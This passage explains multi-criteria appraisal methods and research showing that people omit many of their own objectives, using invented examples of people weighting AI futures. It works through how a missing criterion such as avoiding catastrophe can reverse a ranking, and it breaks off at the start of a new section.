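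Coburn and colleagues defend such absolute judgements against the many economists who consider them irrational. They compare them to the order of words in a dictionary, where a word beginning with A comes before a word beginning with B whatever letters follow. This shows that people can rank things consistently without making trade-offs, though a consistent rule can still be bad. If Owen's principle forbids any chance of catastrophe, it may rule out every AI future on offer. He could set a maximum acceptable risk instead, but he would have to choose that maximum and judge which futures exceed it.

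Ruling out a future also means less than ruling out a policy. Coburn and colleagues define options as courses of action, which a government can decline to take. Nobody can decline a scenario in that way, so if Owen calls a future "unacceptable", the organisers learn how bad he thinks it would be but still have to ask him what should be done to avoid it. Royuela, Eames and Buckingham nevertheless adapted the method to scenarios for the long-term sustainable development of a small island, in a 2016 paper listed in the University of Sussex's *Publications and resources*.

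The interviews also take a lot of time. At two hours each, interviewing a hundred participants would take 200 hours before any analysis. The 2025 version has a new chapter on video interviews, which could reduce travel, but Coburn and colleagues do not recommend them as best practice. They warn that the method could turn into a kind of survey without careful effort to replace the lost discussion.

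### Deliberative Mapping

*Deliberative mapping*, by Burgess, Stirling and colleagues, describes a method that combines this kind of scoring with group discussion. It was first used to study the "kidney gap", the shortage of donor kidneys for transplant. Four citizens' panels from north London met over three months. Specialists appraised the same problem separately, mostly in individual interviews, and the whole project took a year and a half, according to the STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes*, a set of short guides to research methods.

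*Citizens' panels in Deliberative Mapping* (2004) describes six panel sessions and a workshop. The panellists spend the first two sessions learning about the problem and the options. In the third session, they draft criteria individually, discuss them in pairs, and then negotiate one list as a group. In the fourth session, each panellist puts preliminary scores on posters, where everyone can see how much the scores differ, and the panel decides what to ask the specialists.

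Next, at the joint workshop, specialists respond to the panels' questions in the morning, and panellists can approach any specialist informally in the afternoon. In the fifth session, the panellists return to their own panels, discuss whether the workshop changed their minds, revise their scores individually, and divide 100 points among the criteria. They review the results in the sixth session.

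A panellist benefits from hearing criteria she would not have thought of herself. Nadia, for example, might never have considered human control until Owen mentioned it. Drafting alone first makes her less likely to copy whoever speaks first. The panel also gets shared definitions, which let it compare and combine its members' scores.

The drawback of a shared list is that participants don't keep lists of their own. Suppose Owen proposes "people can shut AI down", another panellist proposes "less online fraud", and the panel merges them into "safety". Owen would give Take-Off 10 for the first and 70 for the second, because its powerful AI systems are good at catching fraudsters. If he scores "safety" as the panel defined it, he might settle on 40, which overstates how well he thinks Take-Off does on shutting AI down, the part he cares about. If he gives it 10, he records his view of that part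 accurately, but the panel's average then combines scores for different things. He can't fix this with weights, because any points he gives to safety also count for fraud.

Another difficulty is that the panel agrees on its criteria in the third session, before the joint workshop. Panellists revise their scores and set their weights after the workshop, but the guide does not provide a session for rewriting the list of criteria. This may not matter much for kidney transplants, since most people can guess what is at stake. When the topic is AI, however, a specialist might describe a danger that nobody on the panel had heard of, and the panel might have no criterion for scoring it. Organisers could fix this by reopening the list after the workshop.

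Organisers also have to decide who sits together. The kidney project divided its panels by gender and socioeconomic background so that people would feel confident enough to speak. But panellists with similar backgrounds may overlook the same things. The STEPS Centre says Deliberative Mapping aims to reveal disagreement, and *Deliberative mapping*, a guide from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, says the method cannot deliver a consensus. Yet each panel has to agree on a list of criteria, so disagreements about what matters can be lost before scoring begins.

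### Stirling's argument about power

The simplest argument for letting participants choose their own criteria is that people are the authority on their own values. An AI researcher may know better than Nadia whether a system is likely to escape human control, and that knowledge is relevant to the scores. But it doesn't entitle the researcher to decide how much Nadia should care about control, or what else should matter to her.

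In his guide to the method, the University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping* (2019), Stirling also writes that appraisals are often vulnerable to the framing decisions of researchers or their sponsors. Whoever frames an appraisal has the power to influence its result without falsifying any scores. For example, if an AI company commissioned a comparison of futures by growth, innovation and competitiveness, a future with rapid progress would probably win.

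Stirling distinguishes between "closing down" an appraisal, so that it produces a single recommendation, and "opening up" the appraisal, so that people can see how the answer changes with the perspective and assumptions behind it. In a 2008 essay, he argued that participatory exercises are as easy to frame for a sponsor's purposes as expert analysis. Coburn and colleagues apply this distinction to their own method, and warn that using the method only to produce one combined ranking closes down the debate.

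Organisers keep a good deal of power even when they don't choose the criteria. They write the focal goal, pick the core options and recruit the participants. Coburn and colleagues count the choice of options and perspectives among the most crucial influences on the results of any appraisal. A participant who hears that the goal is "to get the most out of AI" will probably list different criteria from one who hears that it is "to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely". Coburn and colleagues suggest that an outside panel could oversee such choices, but this would help only if its members disagreed with one another.

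Opening up an appraisal can also leave the final choice to somebody less accountable than the organisers. According to the STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes*, the results of Multicriteria Mapping are "maps" that show how the appraisal varies, with no automatic average. A minister who receives forty maps of AI futures must still make a decision, and could cite whichever map supports what she already wanted. Publishing all forty would at least let her critics see which ones she ignored.

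### Values that take shape during the interview

Even if people are the authority on their own values, decades of psychological research suggest that those values are not already complete and in order when an interviewer asks about them. In experiments published from 1971 onwards, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that which of two bets people seemed to value more depended on how the researchers asked. One bet offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a small chance of a larger one. Many people, including gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, preferred the first bet when they had to choose, but put a higher price on the second.

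Psychologists concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, especially when the choice is unfamiliar or requires them to trade one value against another. Both conditions hold for AI futures. Nadia has surely cared about her income and her safety for years, but she has probably never considered how much economic growth she would give up for a little more human control. She may have settled on a weight of 0.8 for income during the interview, and she could have settled on a different one.

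How an interviewer sets up the weighting could affect the result. Coburn and colleagues treat their two starting points, 10 for the least important criterion and 50 for a reference criterion, as equally valid. If people adjust too little from the number they start with, as they do in many other tasks, the two starting points will give different weights. The number of criteria could also matter. Someone who spreads 100 points evenly over income, freedom, health and safety gives safety 25. If she split safety into accidents, crime and catastrophe and again spread her points evenly, those three would get 50 in total.

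Participants may also leave criteria that matter to them off their lists. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people working without help often fail to name up to half of the objectives they later consider important. Nadia may therefore be unable to list everything that matters to her, even if she is the final judge of whether something does.

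This doesn't give experts a better claim to choose the criteria, because a fixed list also shapes people's preferences, and probably more strongly, since it tells them what to think about. Constructed preferences aren't necessarily arbitrary either. Someone who has heard the arguments and thought about a conflict between two of her values may have a more considered view than she had at the start. Deliberative Mapping relies on this when it lets panellists change their scores after questioning specialists. But if people form their preferences during the exercise, it is harder to claim that the resulting weights are simply what the public wants. Coburn and colleagues accept this when they tell interviewers to present a ranking as a "snapshot" that may change with further reflection.

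A more specific weakness of their procedure is that participants see the ranking and can then change their weights until they are happy with it. Coburn and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should not rely on mathematics to decide what their view ought to be. But if Nadia wanted Take-Off to win all along and raised the weight on income until it did, an analyst would be wrong to report that she prefers Take-Off because she gives income a weight of 0.8, since she chose that weight to fit her preference.

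Organisers can check for some of these effects. They can save both the weights each participant gave before seeing the ranking and the final weights. They can use one starting method with half the participants and the other with the rest, and interview some people again a month later. If Nadia's ranking of the futures stayed the same through these checks, it would be much better evidence of what she values than her satisfaction at the end of a two-hour interview.

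## How many of their own objectives people leave out

Checks on Nadia's weights cover only the criteria on her list. If she never thought of human control, her ranking could stay the same for a month and still leave out something she cares about. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested how often people leave out objectives when they think about their own choice of business school or summer job. The estimate that people often fail to name up to half of the objectives that matter to them comes from this study.

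### Write, tick, match, rate

In each of the three studies, participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in the decision. They then ticked the relevant items on a prepared master list of about 30 possible objectives and compared these with their own list. A student who had written "near my family" and ticked "geographic location", for example, could record a match. Bond and colleagues counted every ticked item without a match as an objective the participant had missed. Finally, participants ranked or rated the items by importance.

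The first study took place at a charity event, where full-time MBA students from eight universities on the US East Coast imagined choosing a school again. The 62 who completed the forms correctly wrote down 7.4 objectives on average. They then ticked an average of 13.6 of the 28 items on the master list, including 7.6 that they hadn't written down. They were less likely to leave out the objectives that mattered most to them. Only 10% had left out the one they ranked first, though 71% had left out at least one of their top five.

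Bond and colleagues asked 70 executive MBA students to circle their ten most important objectives, then emailed them those ten about a week later to put in order. They delayed the ranking because students who have just compared two lists might rank their own entries highly to look competent. The students had missed an average of 7.7 of the 14.3 objectives they ticked. Of the 63 who sent back a ranking, 35% had missed the objective they now put first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five.

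The 35% is close to what chance would produce. On average, students had missed 3.8 of the ten items they circled, so about 38% would have put a missed item first if they had ranked their ten at random. After a week, then, whether a student had written an objective herself made little difference to its rank. The missed objectives may have been about as important as the others, but the result would also look similar if students had no firm order of preference within their ten and ranked them somewhat haphazardly.

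In the third study, Bond and colleagues asked MBA students who were looking for a summer internship to think about their objectives for a week, sent them a reminder, and encouraged them to consult other people. The 28 who finished the study had still missed, on average, 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they ticked. About five days later, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for those they had written. The sample was small and may have been unusual. The researchers had emailed about 250 students and presented the study as a possible help with choosing an internship, so students who already felt sure what they wanted had less reason to sign up.

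Keeney had found something similar at Seagate Technology, a disk-drive maker. In 1995 he began helping the company set objectives for a software business it was assembling from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics they had barely covered, and sent each one a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. Five of the twelve did not mention significant profits, though they almost certainly cared about them. Only one named any objective for society, even though Keeney's prompts included that topic.

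The Seagate figure is weaker evidence than the student results. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list showed what the business wanted to achieve, but they did not each tick the objectives they personally considered relevant. A finance director might accept that the company needs common product standards without thinking of them as his concern.

### Forgetting or agreeing

Bond and colleagues conclude that people overlook objectives they already hold. A sceptic could reply that people got those objectives from the master list. A student who reads that an internship might let her work with a diverse group of people may tick the item because it sounds reasonable or because ticking it takes no effort.

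Survey researchers have long known that offering a list of answers can change what people say. *Wiki surveys*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes a 1979 experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some people chose from five answers on a card, such as high income or short hours, and others answered in their own words. The two groups gave very different answers.

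Even a short exercise can change what people say they value. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites earlier studies in which brief interventions, or just a request to reflect, changed people's reported value priorities. In its own experiment, people spent up to ten minutes with an AI model thinking through a conflict of values, and their reported priorities shifted temporarily towards personal concerns.

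Bond and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, arguing that participants answered anonymously and so had little reason to tick extra items to look thorough. This defence is weak for the two studies in which the researchers emailed each participant an individual list. They also argue, more convincingly, that people would be unlikely to give high ratings to items they had ticked for show. But a student whom the list had persuaded that an item mattered would also rate it highly.

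The week's delay in the executive study protected only the order of the top ten objectives from the master list's influence. Students had circled those ten on the day they saw the list, straight after matching. If the list made an objective seem more important than it was, students could have circled it before the delay began.

In the internship study, the researchers added a bogus objective, the chance to mentor other employees, to the items that students rated. No student had written it, and it scored only 2.9 out of 9, so students were not giving high marks to everything. But the researchers had left it off the master list, so students couldn't tick it, and we can't tell from this check whether people tick plausible items just because they are there.

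Students also rated better communication skills, an item on the master list that only five of them had ticked a few days earlier. It still averaged 4.7, close to the middle of the scale. Missed objectives averaged 6.8, which is well above that but would be more impressive if unwanted items scored close to 1.

The best evidence that people leave out objectives they consider important comes from a 2010 follow-up by Bond and colleagues, in which some participants had a second chance to add objectives before they saw a master list. In one experiment with 295 MBA students, most of those who were told that people usually miss more than half of their objectives added some. They rated these additions, which no master list had suggested, about as important as their first entries (7.2 and 7.3 out of 9).

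Second attempts recovered only some of the missing objectives. In another of the 2010 experiments, 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic ticked an average of 21.9 objectives on the master list, 12.3 of which they had missed at the first attempt. When they tried again with category headings as prompts, they added 2.9 of these. The remaining nine or so could be objectives they had forgotten, objectives the master list had suggested, or a mixture.

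People's later choices would be a better test than their ratings. If students who left "a specific location" off their own lists but ticked it later then turned down better-paid internships elsewhere, location must have mattered to them. Bond and colleagues did not track which internships the students took, and they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

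In *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues review the ten most common methods of measuring how important a feature is to people, and argue that different methods measure different dimensions of importance. The objectives people name unprompted and those they endorse when asked may therefore be important in different senses, so it may be a mistake to treat either list as the true one.

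### How the master list affects the count

The share of objectives that people miss depends partly on how finely the researchers divide the master list. The internship list had separate items for a better résumé, attractiveness to full-time employers and a possible job offer from the same firm. A student who wrote "a good career" could match that to all three, but if she matched it to only one, the other two would count as omissions.

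Many of these items are also means rather than ends. For example, most people want a better résumé to get a better job. Bond and colleagues counted means and ends together, so the studies do not show what share of the ends people missed.

Other features of the method make the count too low. Some students matched their entries very generously. One matched a wish for colleagues from many cultures and disciplines to the chance to meet senior managers. The researchers also can't count an objective that neither they nor the student thought of. Their list had gaps, even though they had talked to former MBA students before writing it. At the charity event, students wrote an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on the list, and the researchers added three popular ones for the next study, including the school's ranking.

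Organisers who ask an AI model for a list of objectives may also get an incomplete one. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert had GPT-4o Mini write objectives for six organisational and policy decisions, and compared the results with lists that decision analysts had published. The model's lists had a median completeness score of 2.75 out of 7. Its list for the evacuation of large buildings left out the risk to rescuers, among other things. Keeney, who had published the original list for that problem, thought the model's lists were better than most individuals could produce, but not fit for a good decision analysis. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o Mini and may do better.

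### Why people miss objectives

In 2010, Bond and colleagues attributed people's missing objectives to thinking that is too narrow and too shallow. A student who thinks too narrowly might list several objectives about her career and none about enjoying the summer. One who thinks too shallowly lists too few objectives even on the subjects she considers.

First, 94 students listed their objectives for buying a poster. They then saw a list of 36 possible objectives and were asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% described thinking too little. These answers are weak evidence of why the students missed objectives, because people often can't tell why something didn't occur to them. The students had also read in the question that people are frequently surprised by how much they miss, which encouraged them to find fault with their own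 lists.

Bond and colleagues then reanalysed the 2008 results. They divided each master list into four categories and ranked these for each student by how many objectives the student had written in each. In the charity-event study, students had written an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. The researchers calculated that these averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if every ticked objective had been equally likely to come to mind. They consider the difference a strong sign of narrow thinking.

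However, picking out each student's fullest and emptiest categories would produce a gap even if nobody thought narrowly. Suppose that each student ticks 12 objectives, three in each of four categories, and had written down six of them at random. The average would be 1.5 per category, but by luck the fullest category would average about 2.4 and the emptiest about 0.6, or roughly 0.9 above and below that average. The real students' fullest and emptiest categories were less than 0.8 above and below the researchers' predictions. The exact effect of chance depends on how each student's ticks were spread, but chance could account for the whole result.

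Shallow thinking is a better-supported explanation for the omissions, because many students found more objectives when they had a reason to try again. Extra time alone may not be enough, since the internship students had a week and still missed about half of their objectives.

### From students to public planning

The 2010 experiments produced shares similar to those in the original studies. In the table, a "missed" objective is one that participants ticked but had not written in their first list.

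| Participants and decision | People | Objectives ticked | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, business school (2008) | 62 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 56% |
| Executive MBA students, business school (2008) | 70 | 14.3 | 7.7 | 54% |
| MBA students, internship (2008) | 28 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 53% |
| Doctoral students, dissertation (2010) | 20 | 21.9 | 12.3 | 56% |
| New MBA students, business school (2010) | 158 | 18.0 | 8.9 | 49% |

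The last group includes people who received examples or category headings while writing. The agreement is reassuring, but the same three researchers ran all five studies, and all the participants were business students making personal decisions.

*Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019), by a different team, covers 71 stakeholders in five public decisions about regional wastewater systems in Switzerland. People who brainstormed without a list wrote down 3.3 objectives on average and consistently missed ones they later considered important. With a master list, the average rose to 12. Some of that increase is probably because picking an objective from a list is easier than thinking of one.

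The Swiss results also bear on why people leave objectives out. The 3.3 objectives covered 2.9 categories, so nearly every objective was in a new category. That looks more like people stopping early than getting stuck on one category. Different people also thought of different objectives. With the survey's help, the participants in each decision together produced 30 to 38 distinct objectives, and five to nine people were enough to produce them all.

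Aubert, McConville and colleagues later designed a card game to help people think of wastewater objectives (*Gamifying and evaluating problem structuring*, 2022). They tested their procedure with 10 students but had no comparison group to show whether the game reduced omissions.

### What carries over to AI futures

These studies did not ask about AI, so applying them to AI futures is an inference. The MBA students had recently applied to business schools or were looking for internships, but few people have lived through anything like the changes in Take-Off. If people miss half of their objectives for a familiar decision, they will plausibly miss at least half for a future they can hardly picture.

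The evidence that familiarity helps is weak, however. In the 2010 internship experiment, the 141 students who had already chosen an internship initially listed 6.2 objectives on average, and the 154 who were still looking listed 6.6, which is not a reliable difference. Both groups knew a lot about internships, so the comparison doesn't show how complete newcomers would do. The Swiss stakeholders wrote shorter lists than the students, perhaps because a sewage system is less personal than a career, or perhaps because of the online format.

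People might even miss fewer criteria when judging a whole society, because broad values such as health and freedom are easy to name. Nadia could cover a lot by writing "people are safe", but she would then have to remember what can make people unsafe when she scores each future. If she thinks only of crime and accidents, her scores will leave out human control, just as they would if she hadn't listed safety at all.

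A tick on a master list would also be harder to interpret. A business student who reads "good networking contacts" knows at once whether she wants them, but Nadia may never have considered what would happen if people could no longer shut down an AI system. If she ticks "people can shut AI down", she may already have cared about this, may have just realised that she does, or may be trusting the organisers to know what matters. An organiser could ask her which of two futures she would prefer if they differed only in that respect, and why. This would also be worth asking if she left the box empty, since she may not have understood the danger, especially if it was a catastrophe unlike any she had heard of.

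## How a missing criterion changes a ranking

Suppose Nadia leaves catastrophe off her list of criteria because she didn't think of it, though she would care about it if somebody brought it up. The omission may put the wrong future at the top of her ranking, or it may make no difference. An organiser who knows her weights and scores can work out which with simple arithmetic.

### The additive model

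The usual method of multiplying scores by weights and adding up the results is called the additive model:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

In *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal* (2013), Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues applied this formula to both the optimistic and the pessimistic scores from Multicriteria Mapping interviews about ways to respond to climate change.

In another invented example, Nadia compares three futures. In "fast growth", AI advances quickly under weak control. In "steady adoption", it spreads under close oversight, and in "slow progress", it changes little. She lists prosperity (weighted 0.5), health (0.3) and jobs (0.2) as her criteria. She doesn't think of avoiding irreversible catastrophe, but the last column shows how she would score each future on it.

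| Future | Prosperity (0.5) | Health (0.3) | Jobs (0.2) | Total | Avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 95 | 90 | 30 | 80.5 | 10 |
| Steady adoption | 70 | 70 | 65 | 69 | 70 |
| Slow progress | 35 | 40 | 80 | 45.5 | 95 |

Fast growth gets 47.5 points from prosperity, 27 from health and 6 from jobs, and wins comfortably. Its score of 10 on catastrophe has no effect, because leaving a criterion out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

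If Nadia adds catastrophe, she has to take weight from her other criteria, since the weights must add up to 1. The simplest way is to shrink them all in proportion. If she gives catastrophe a weight of 0.2, the other weights fall by a fifth, to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. Each future's new total is then 0.8 times its old total plus 0.2 times its catastrophe score. For fast growth, that is 64.4 + 2 = 66.4.

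| Weight on catastrophe | Fast growth | Steady adoption | Slow progress | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 45.5 | Fast growth |
| 0.1 | 73.5 | 69.1 | 50.5 | Fast growth |
| 0.2 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 55.4 | Steady adoption |
| 0.3 | 59.4 | 69.3 | 60.4 | Steady adoption |
| 0.5 | 45.3 | 69.5 | 70.3 | Slow progress |

Steady adoption's total hardly changes, because it scores about as well on catastrophe as on the other criteria. It moves into first place because fast growth's total falls.

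### The reversal point

Let D be the leader's margin over a challenger on the listed criteria, and d the challenger's lead on the missing one. If the missing criterion gets a weight of w, the leader's margin shrinks to (1 − w) × D, and the challenger gains w × d. The two futures tie when these are equal:

(1 − w) × D = w × d, which gives w = D / (D + d)

Fast growth scores 11.5 points higher than steady adoption on Nadia's list but 60 points lower on catastrophe, so the two tie when catastrophe has a weight of 11.5 / 71.5, or about 0.16. Slow progress overtakes fast growth at a weight of 35 / 120, or about 0.29, and overtakes steady adoption at 23.5 / 48.5, or about 0.48.

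If Nadia is unsure of a score, she can repeat the calculation with a different one. For example, if she had given fast growth 60 for avoiding catastrophe, steady adoption would lead by only 10 points on that criterion, and the reversal point would rise to 0.53.

The formula applies only if Nadia shrinks the other weights in proportion, which she might not want to do. If she took all the weight for catastrophe from prosperity, on which fast growth does best, steady adoption would overtake fast growth when catastrophe's weight reached 0.14. If she took it all from jobs, on which fast growth does worst, the order would stay the same even after she had moved the whole 0.2. An organiser who adds a criterion on her behalf should ask her which other criteria should lose weight.

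Decision analysts have long had a verbal version of this calculation. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa suggested a "test of importance", in which the analyst asks whether the best course of action could change if a criterion were left out. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, believe that few analysts use the test, presumably because people find the question hard to answer in their heads. Nadia would have to compare three futures on four criteria while imagining that one criterion was gone.

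### When an omission is harmless

Leaving out a criterion cannot change which future ranks first if the leader scores at least as well on it as every challenger, or if the person would have given it less weight than the reversal point. On a scale from 0 to 100, no challenger can lead by more than 100 points on the missing criterion, so the reversal point is never below D / (D + 100). For Nadia's two leading futures, that minimum is 0.10. If she would give every missing criterion less than a tenth of her weight, adding any one of them would not put steady adoption first.

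A small lead is much easier to overturn. The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives an illustrative example with four criteria, weighted 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. Option A wins with 85 points to option C's 78.5. If the analysts had left out the fourth criterion, C would have won by 87.1 to 82.4. A scores 100 on that criterion and C only 30, so a weight of about 6% is enough to put A ahead.

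In *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Kusumastuti and John (2024) compared the full results of published analyses, from fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management, with the results from using only some of the objectives. The damage from missing objectives was "highly variable" and depended on how the objectives were correlated, how closely the alternatives competed, and how unequal the weights were. These findings fit the formula, in which close competition means a small D and the correlations affect the size of d.

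A listed criterion can stand in for a missing one if the two are correlated. In Nadia's example, futures that score well on jobs also score well on avoiding catastrophe. If she had given jobs a weight above about 0.40, steady adoption would have ranked above fast growth even though she hadn't thought of catastrophe. But she gave most of the weight to prosperity and health, and futures that score well on those score worse on avoiding catastrophe. Omitting a criterion is most dangerous when it conflicts with the heavily weighted ones, as many people expect safety to conflict with rapid growth.

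Marttunen and colleagues tested how omitting objectives affected the ranking in a real decision about wastewater near Zurich, in which ten stakeholders had weighted 19 objectives and compared 13 alternatives. One objective, low contamination of groundwater by biocides, could not affect the ranking because the best and worst alternatives had the same score on it. The researchers removed six other objectives that seemed to matter least and rescaled the remaining weights proportionally. The top alternative changed for only one of the ten stakeholders, whose first and second choices swapped places.

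This is reassuring for analysts who want to shorten a list, but less so when participants forget criteria. The researchers chose the six objectives because removing them seemed unlikely to do much harm, and Kołodziejczyk and Sałabun (2025) likewise remove the least important criteria first in their simulations of how stable rankings are. People who write their own lists do not choose their omissions this carefully. In another test, Marttunen and colleagues gave all the objectives equal weight and then changed one weight at a time to 0 and to 0.25. For 12 of the 18 objectives, the ranking of the five leading alternatives stayed the same. But when they varied the weight on how much of users' time the system would take, the leading alternative fell from first place to fourth.

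People who forget one criterion have usually forgotten several. The formula still applies if w is the combined weight of all the missing criteria and d is the challenger's weighted average lead on them. In the internship study by Bond and colleagues, students missed about half of their objectives and rated the missed ones almost as highly as the ones they had written. If Nadia's missing criteria deserved half of her total weight, steady adoption would need an average lead of only 11.5 points on them to draw level. Fast growth might score higher on some of them, which would cancel out part of the effect.

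People can also leave out a criterion for reasons other than forgetting it. *Hidden Attributes and the Display of Information in Multiobjective Analysis* points out that decision-makers sometimes hide an objective, consciously or not, and that analysts leave out objectives they cannot measure. The omission affects the ranking in the same way whatever the reason, but reminding people would help only those who forgot.

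### Ten people with different lists

Suppose that ten people agree on every score in the table and on the relative weights of prosperity, health and jobs. Nine of them, including Nadia, list only those three criteria. The tenth, Owen, also lists catastrophe and gives it a weight of 0.3, so he ranks steady adoption first with a score of 69.3, ahead of slow progress with 60.4 and fast growth with 59.4.

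The organiser may want a single result for the group. *Overview of methods for stakeholder identification and elicitation of preferences from stakeholders* (Curley, 2025), guidance for European projects on automated driving, describes a common procedure in which analysts turn each stakeholder's preferences into weights, combine these into one set, and then use the additive model. If the organiser averages the ten people's weights and counts a missing criterion as zero, catastrophe gets a weight of 0.03, and fast growth wins by 78.4 to 69.0.

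Each additional person who lists catastrophe at 0.3 raises the average by 0.03. With five such people, the average is 0.15 and fast growth still scores higher, 69.9 to 69.2. A sixth raises the average to 0.18, which is past the reversal point, so steady adoption scores higher, 69.2 to 67.8.

Some of the nine may have left catastrophe out only because they never thought of it. If they would have given it 0.15 on average after a reminder, the group's average would be 0.165 and steady adoption would win. Averaging only the answers given would be no better, because catastrophe would then get 0.3 from Owen's answer alone. The organiser can only find out what the nine would have answered by asking them.

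Averages can also produce a winner that nobody ranked first. Suppose four of the ten list catastrophe as a criterion, with a weight of 0.5. They rank slow progress first, narrowly ahead of steady adoption, while the other six rank fast growth first. The average weight on catastrophe is 0.2, which puts steady adoption at the top of the combined ranking. This may be a sensible compromise, since steady adoption is everybody's second choice. But a minister who saw only the combined ranking would not know that the group had split six to four between two very different futures.

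If the organiser shows all ten rankings instead, the minister can see the split and which criterion caused it. A few hundred rankings would be hard to read, so somebody would have to group them. Counting first places is a simple way to do this, though it can give a different answer from averaging. If eight of the ten people listed catastrophe at 0.2, all eight would put steady adoption first, but the average weight would be 0.16, just below the reversal point, so fast growth would win.

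Multi-actor multi-criteria analysis (MAMCA), one of the variants that Curley mentions, lets each stakeholder group, such as employers or residents, use its own criteria and weights, and the analyst shows the groups' rankings side by side. This would work well in the six-to-four example if the six were investors and the four were safety researchers, because the minister would see one ranking from each group. But if each group included some of the six and some of the four, the analyst would again be averaging people with different lists, and a concern that only one member of each group had raised could disappear from every group's ranking.

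#### Why the totals are hard to compare

Nadia's total for fast growth is 80.5 and Owen's is 59.4. Each total is an average of the person's scores on his or her own list of criteria, so the totals do not measure liking on a common scale and do not show that Nadia likes this future about a third more than Owen does.

A person can lower all of her totals by adding a criterion on which every future does badly. If Nadia added "no AI-written junk online", scored all three futures 20 on it and gave it a weight of 0.5, her totals would fall from 80.5, 69 and 45.5 to 50.3, 44.5 and 32.8, even though she had not changed her mind about anything else. The order would stay the same, but the gaps between her totals would halve, so she would have less influence on an average of everyone's totals.

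The same total can also reflect quite different opinions if one participant gives zero to the worst future being judged and another reserves it for the worst future imaginable. Comparing their rankings avoids this problem but hides how close each person's decision was.

### What a weight has to measure

Owen's weight of 0.3 for catastrophe has no fixed meaning until the organiser defines scores of 0 and 100. To deal with this, analysts use swing weighting, which sets weights by how much people value going from the bottom of each scale to the top.

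The Government Analysis Function suggests starting with an imaginary option at the bottom of every scale. Nadia would most like to raise prosperity to the top of its scale, so she gives that improvement 100 points. She then rates the other improvements against it, giving health 60 and jobs 40. Dividing each rating by their total, 200, gives her weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If she adds catastrophe and rates its improvement at 40, its weight is 40 / 240, or 0.17, and steady adoption wins. If she rates it at 35, its weight is 0.15, and fast growth wins. The tipping point is about 38, and few people could say with confidence whether their rating was above or below it.

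The rating should also depend on what the ends of the scale represent. Suppose the organiser sets 0 at a 10% chance of catastrophe and 100 at no chance, with equal steps in between. Nadia's scores of 10, 70 and 95 then represent chances of 9%, 3% and 0.5%. If the organiser instead set 0 at certain catastrophe, the same chances would score 91, 97 and 99.5. Steady adoption's lead on this criterion would shrink from 60 points to 6, and the tipping point would rise from 38 to 383.

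The choice of scale should not affect the ranking. Going from certain catastrophe to none removes ten times as much risk as going from a 10% chance to none, so Nadia should multiply her rating by ten. But people tend to adjust too little when a range changes. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) calls this range insensitivity bias and reports that showing people the ranges reduces it. If Nadia gave catastrophe a rating of 40 under both scales, steady adoption would win under the first and fast growth under the second. An organiser could therefore decide the result by choosing the scale, without changing her list of criteria.

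### Splitting a criterion in two

People tend to give the parts of a criterion more total weight than they give the undivided criterion. Marttunen and colleagues reviewed five studies of this splitting bias, and all five found it. Some participants showed it even after researchers told them to avoid it.

Suppose Nadia gives catastrophe a weight of 0.12, and fast growth leads by 72.0 to 69.1. The organiser then splits catastrophe into "no engineered pandemics" and "no loss of control over AI", and Nadia gives each a weight of 0.10. If every future keeps its old catastrophe score on both criteria, only the total weight on catastrophe has changed. It has risen from 0.12 to 0.20, which is enough for steady adoption to win.

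If the organiser instead splits prosperity into wages, growth and new products, those three will probably draw weight away from catastrophe. Merging two criteria tends to lower their combined weight, so a panel that combines several dangers into one criterion called "safety" may give them less weight than its members intended.

One explanation is that people start from equal weights and then adjust them too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* uses this idea to estimate and correct the distortion, drawing on weights from employees of an electric utility. Marttunen and colleagues found no general tendency towards equal weights in 61 real environmental and energy cases, so the explanation may not hold everywhere. In experiments, though, the average weight across a large group tends to be close to 1 divided by the number of criteria.

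That average could determine which scenario wins in Nadia's example. Catastrophe would get a weight of about 0.25 on a list of four criteria, well above the reversal point of 0.16, but about 0.10 on a list of ten. If the six extra criteria left fast growth's lead unchanged, fast growth would win because the list was longer, even if nobody cared any less about catastrophe.

A criterion's position also matters, because people who weight a value tree level by level give a criterion more weight when it is near the top. "Avoiding catastrophe" would therefore tend to get more weight as a top-level criterion beside prosperity than as one of several sub-criteria under safety.

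People who understand these effects can exploit them. In their wastewater paper, Marttunen and colleagues cite the observation that stakeholders like to include objectives that favour the alternative they already prefer. Owen could increase the total weight given to AI dangers by listing six of them separately, and an investor could do the same with six kinds of economic benefit. An organiser can check for this by merging related criteria, asking participants to weight the merged criterion, and seeing whether the ranking changes.

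### When good scores make up for a disaster

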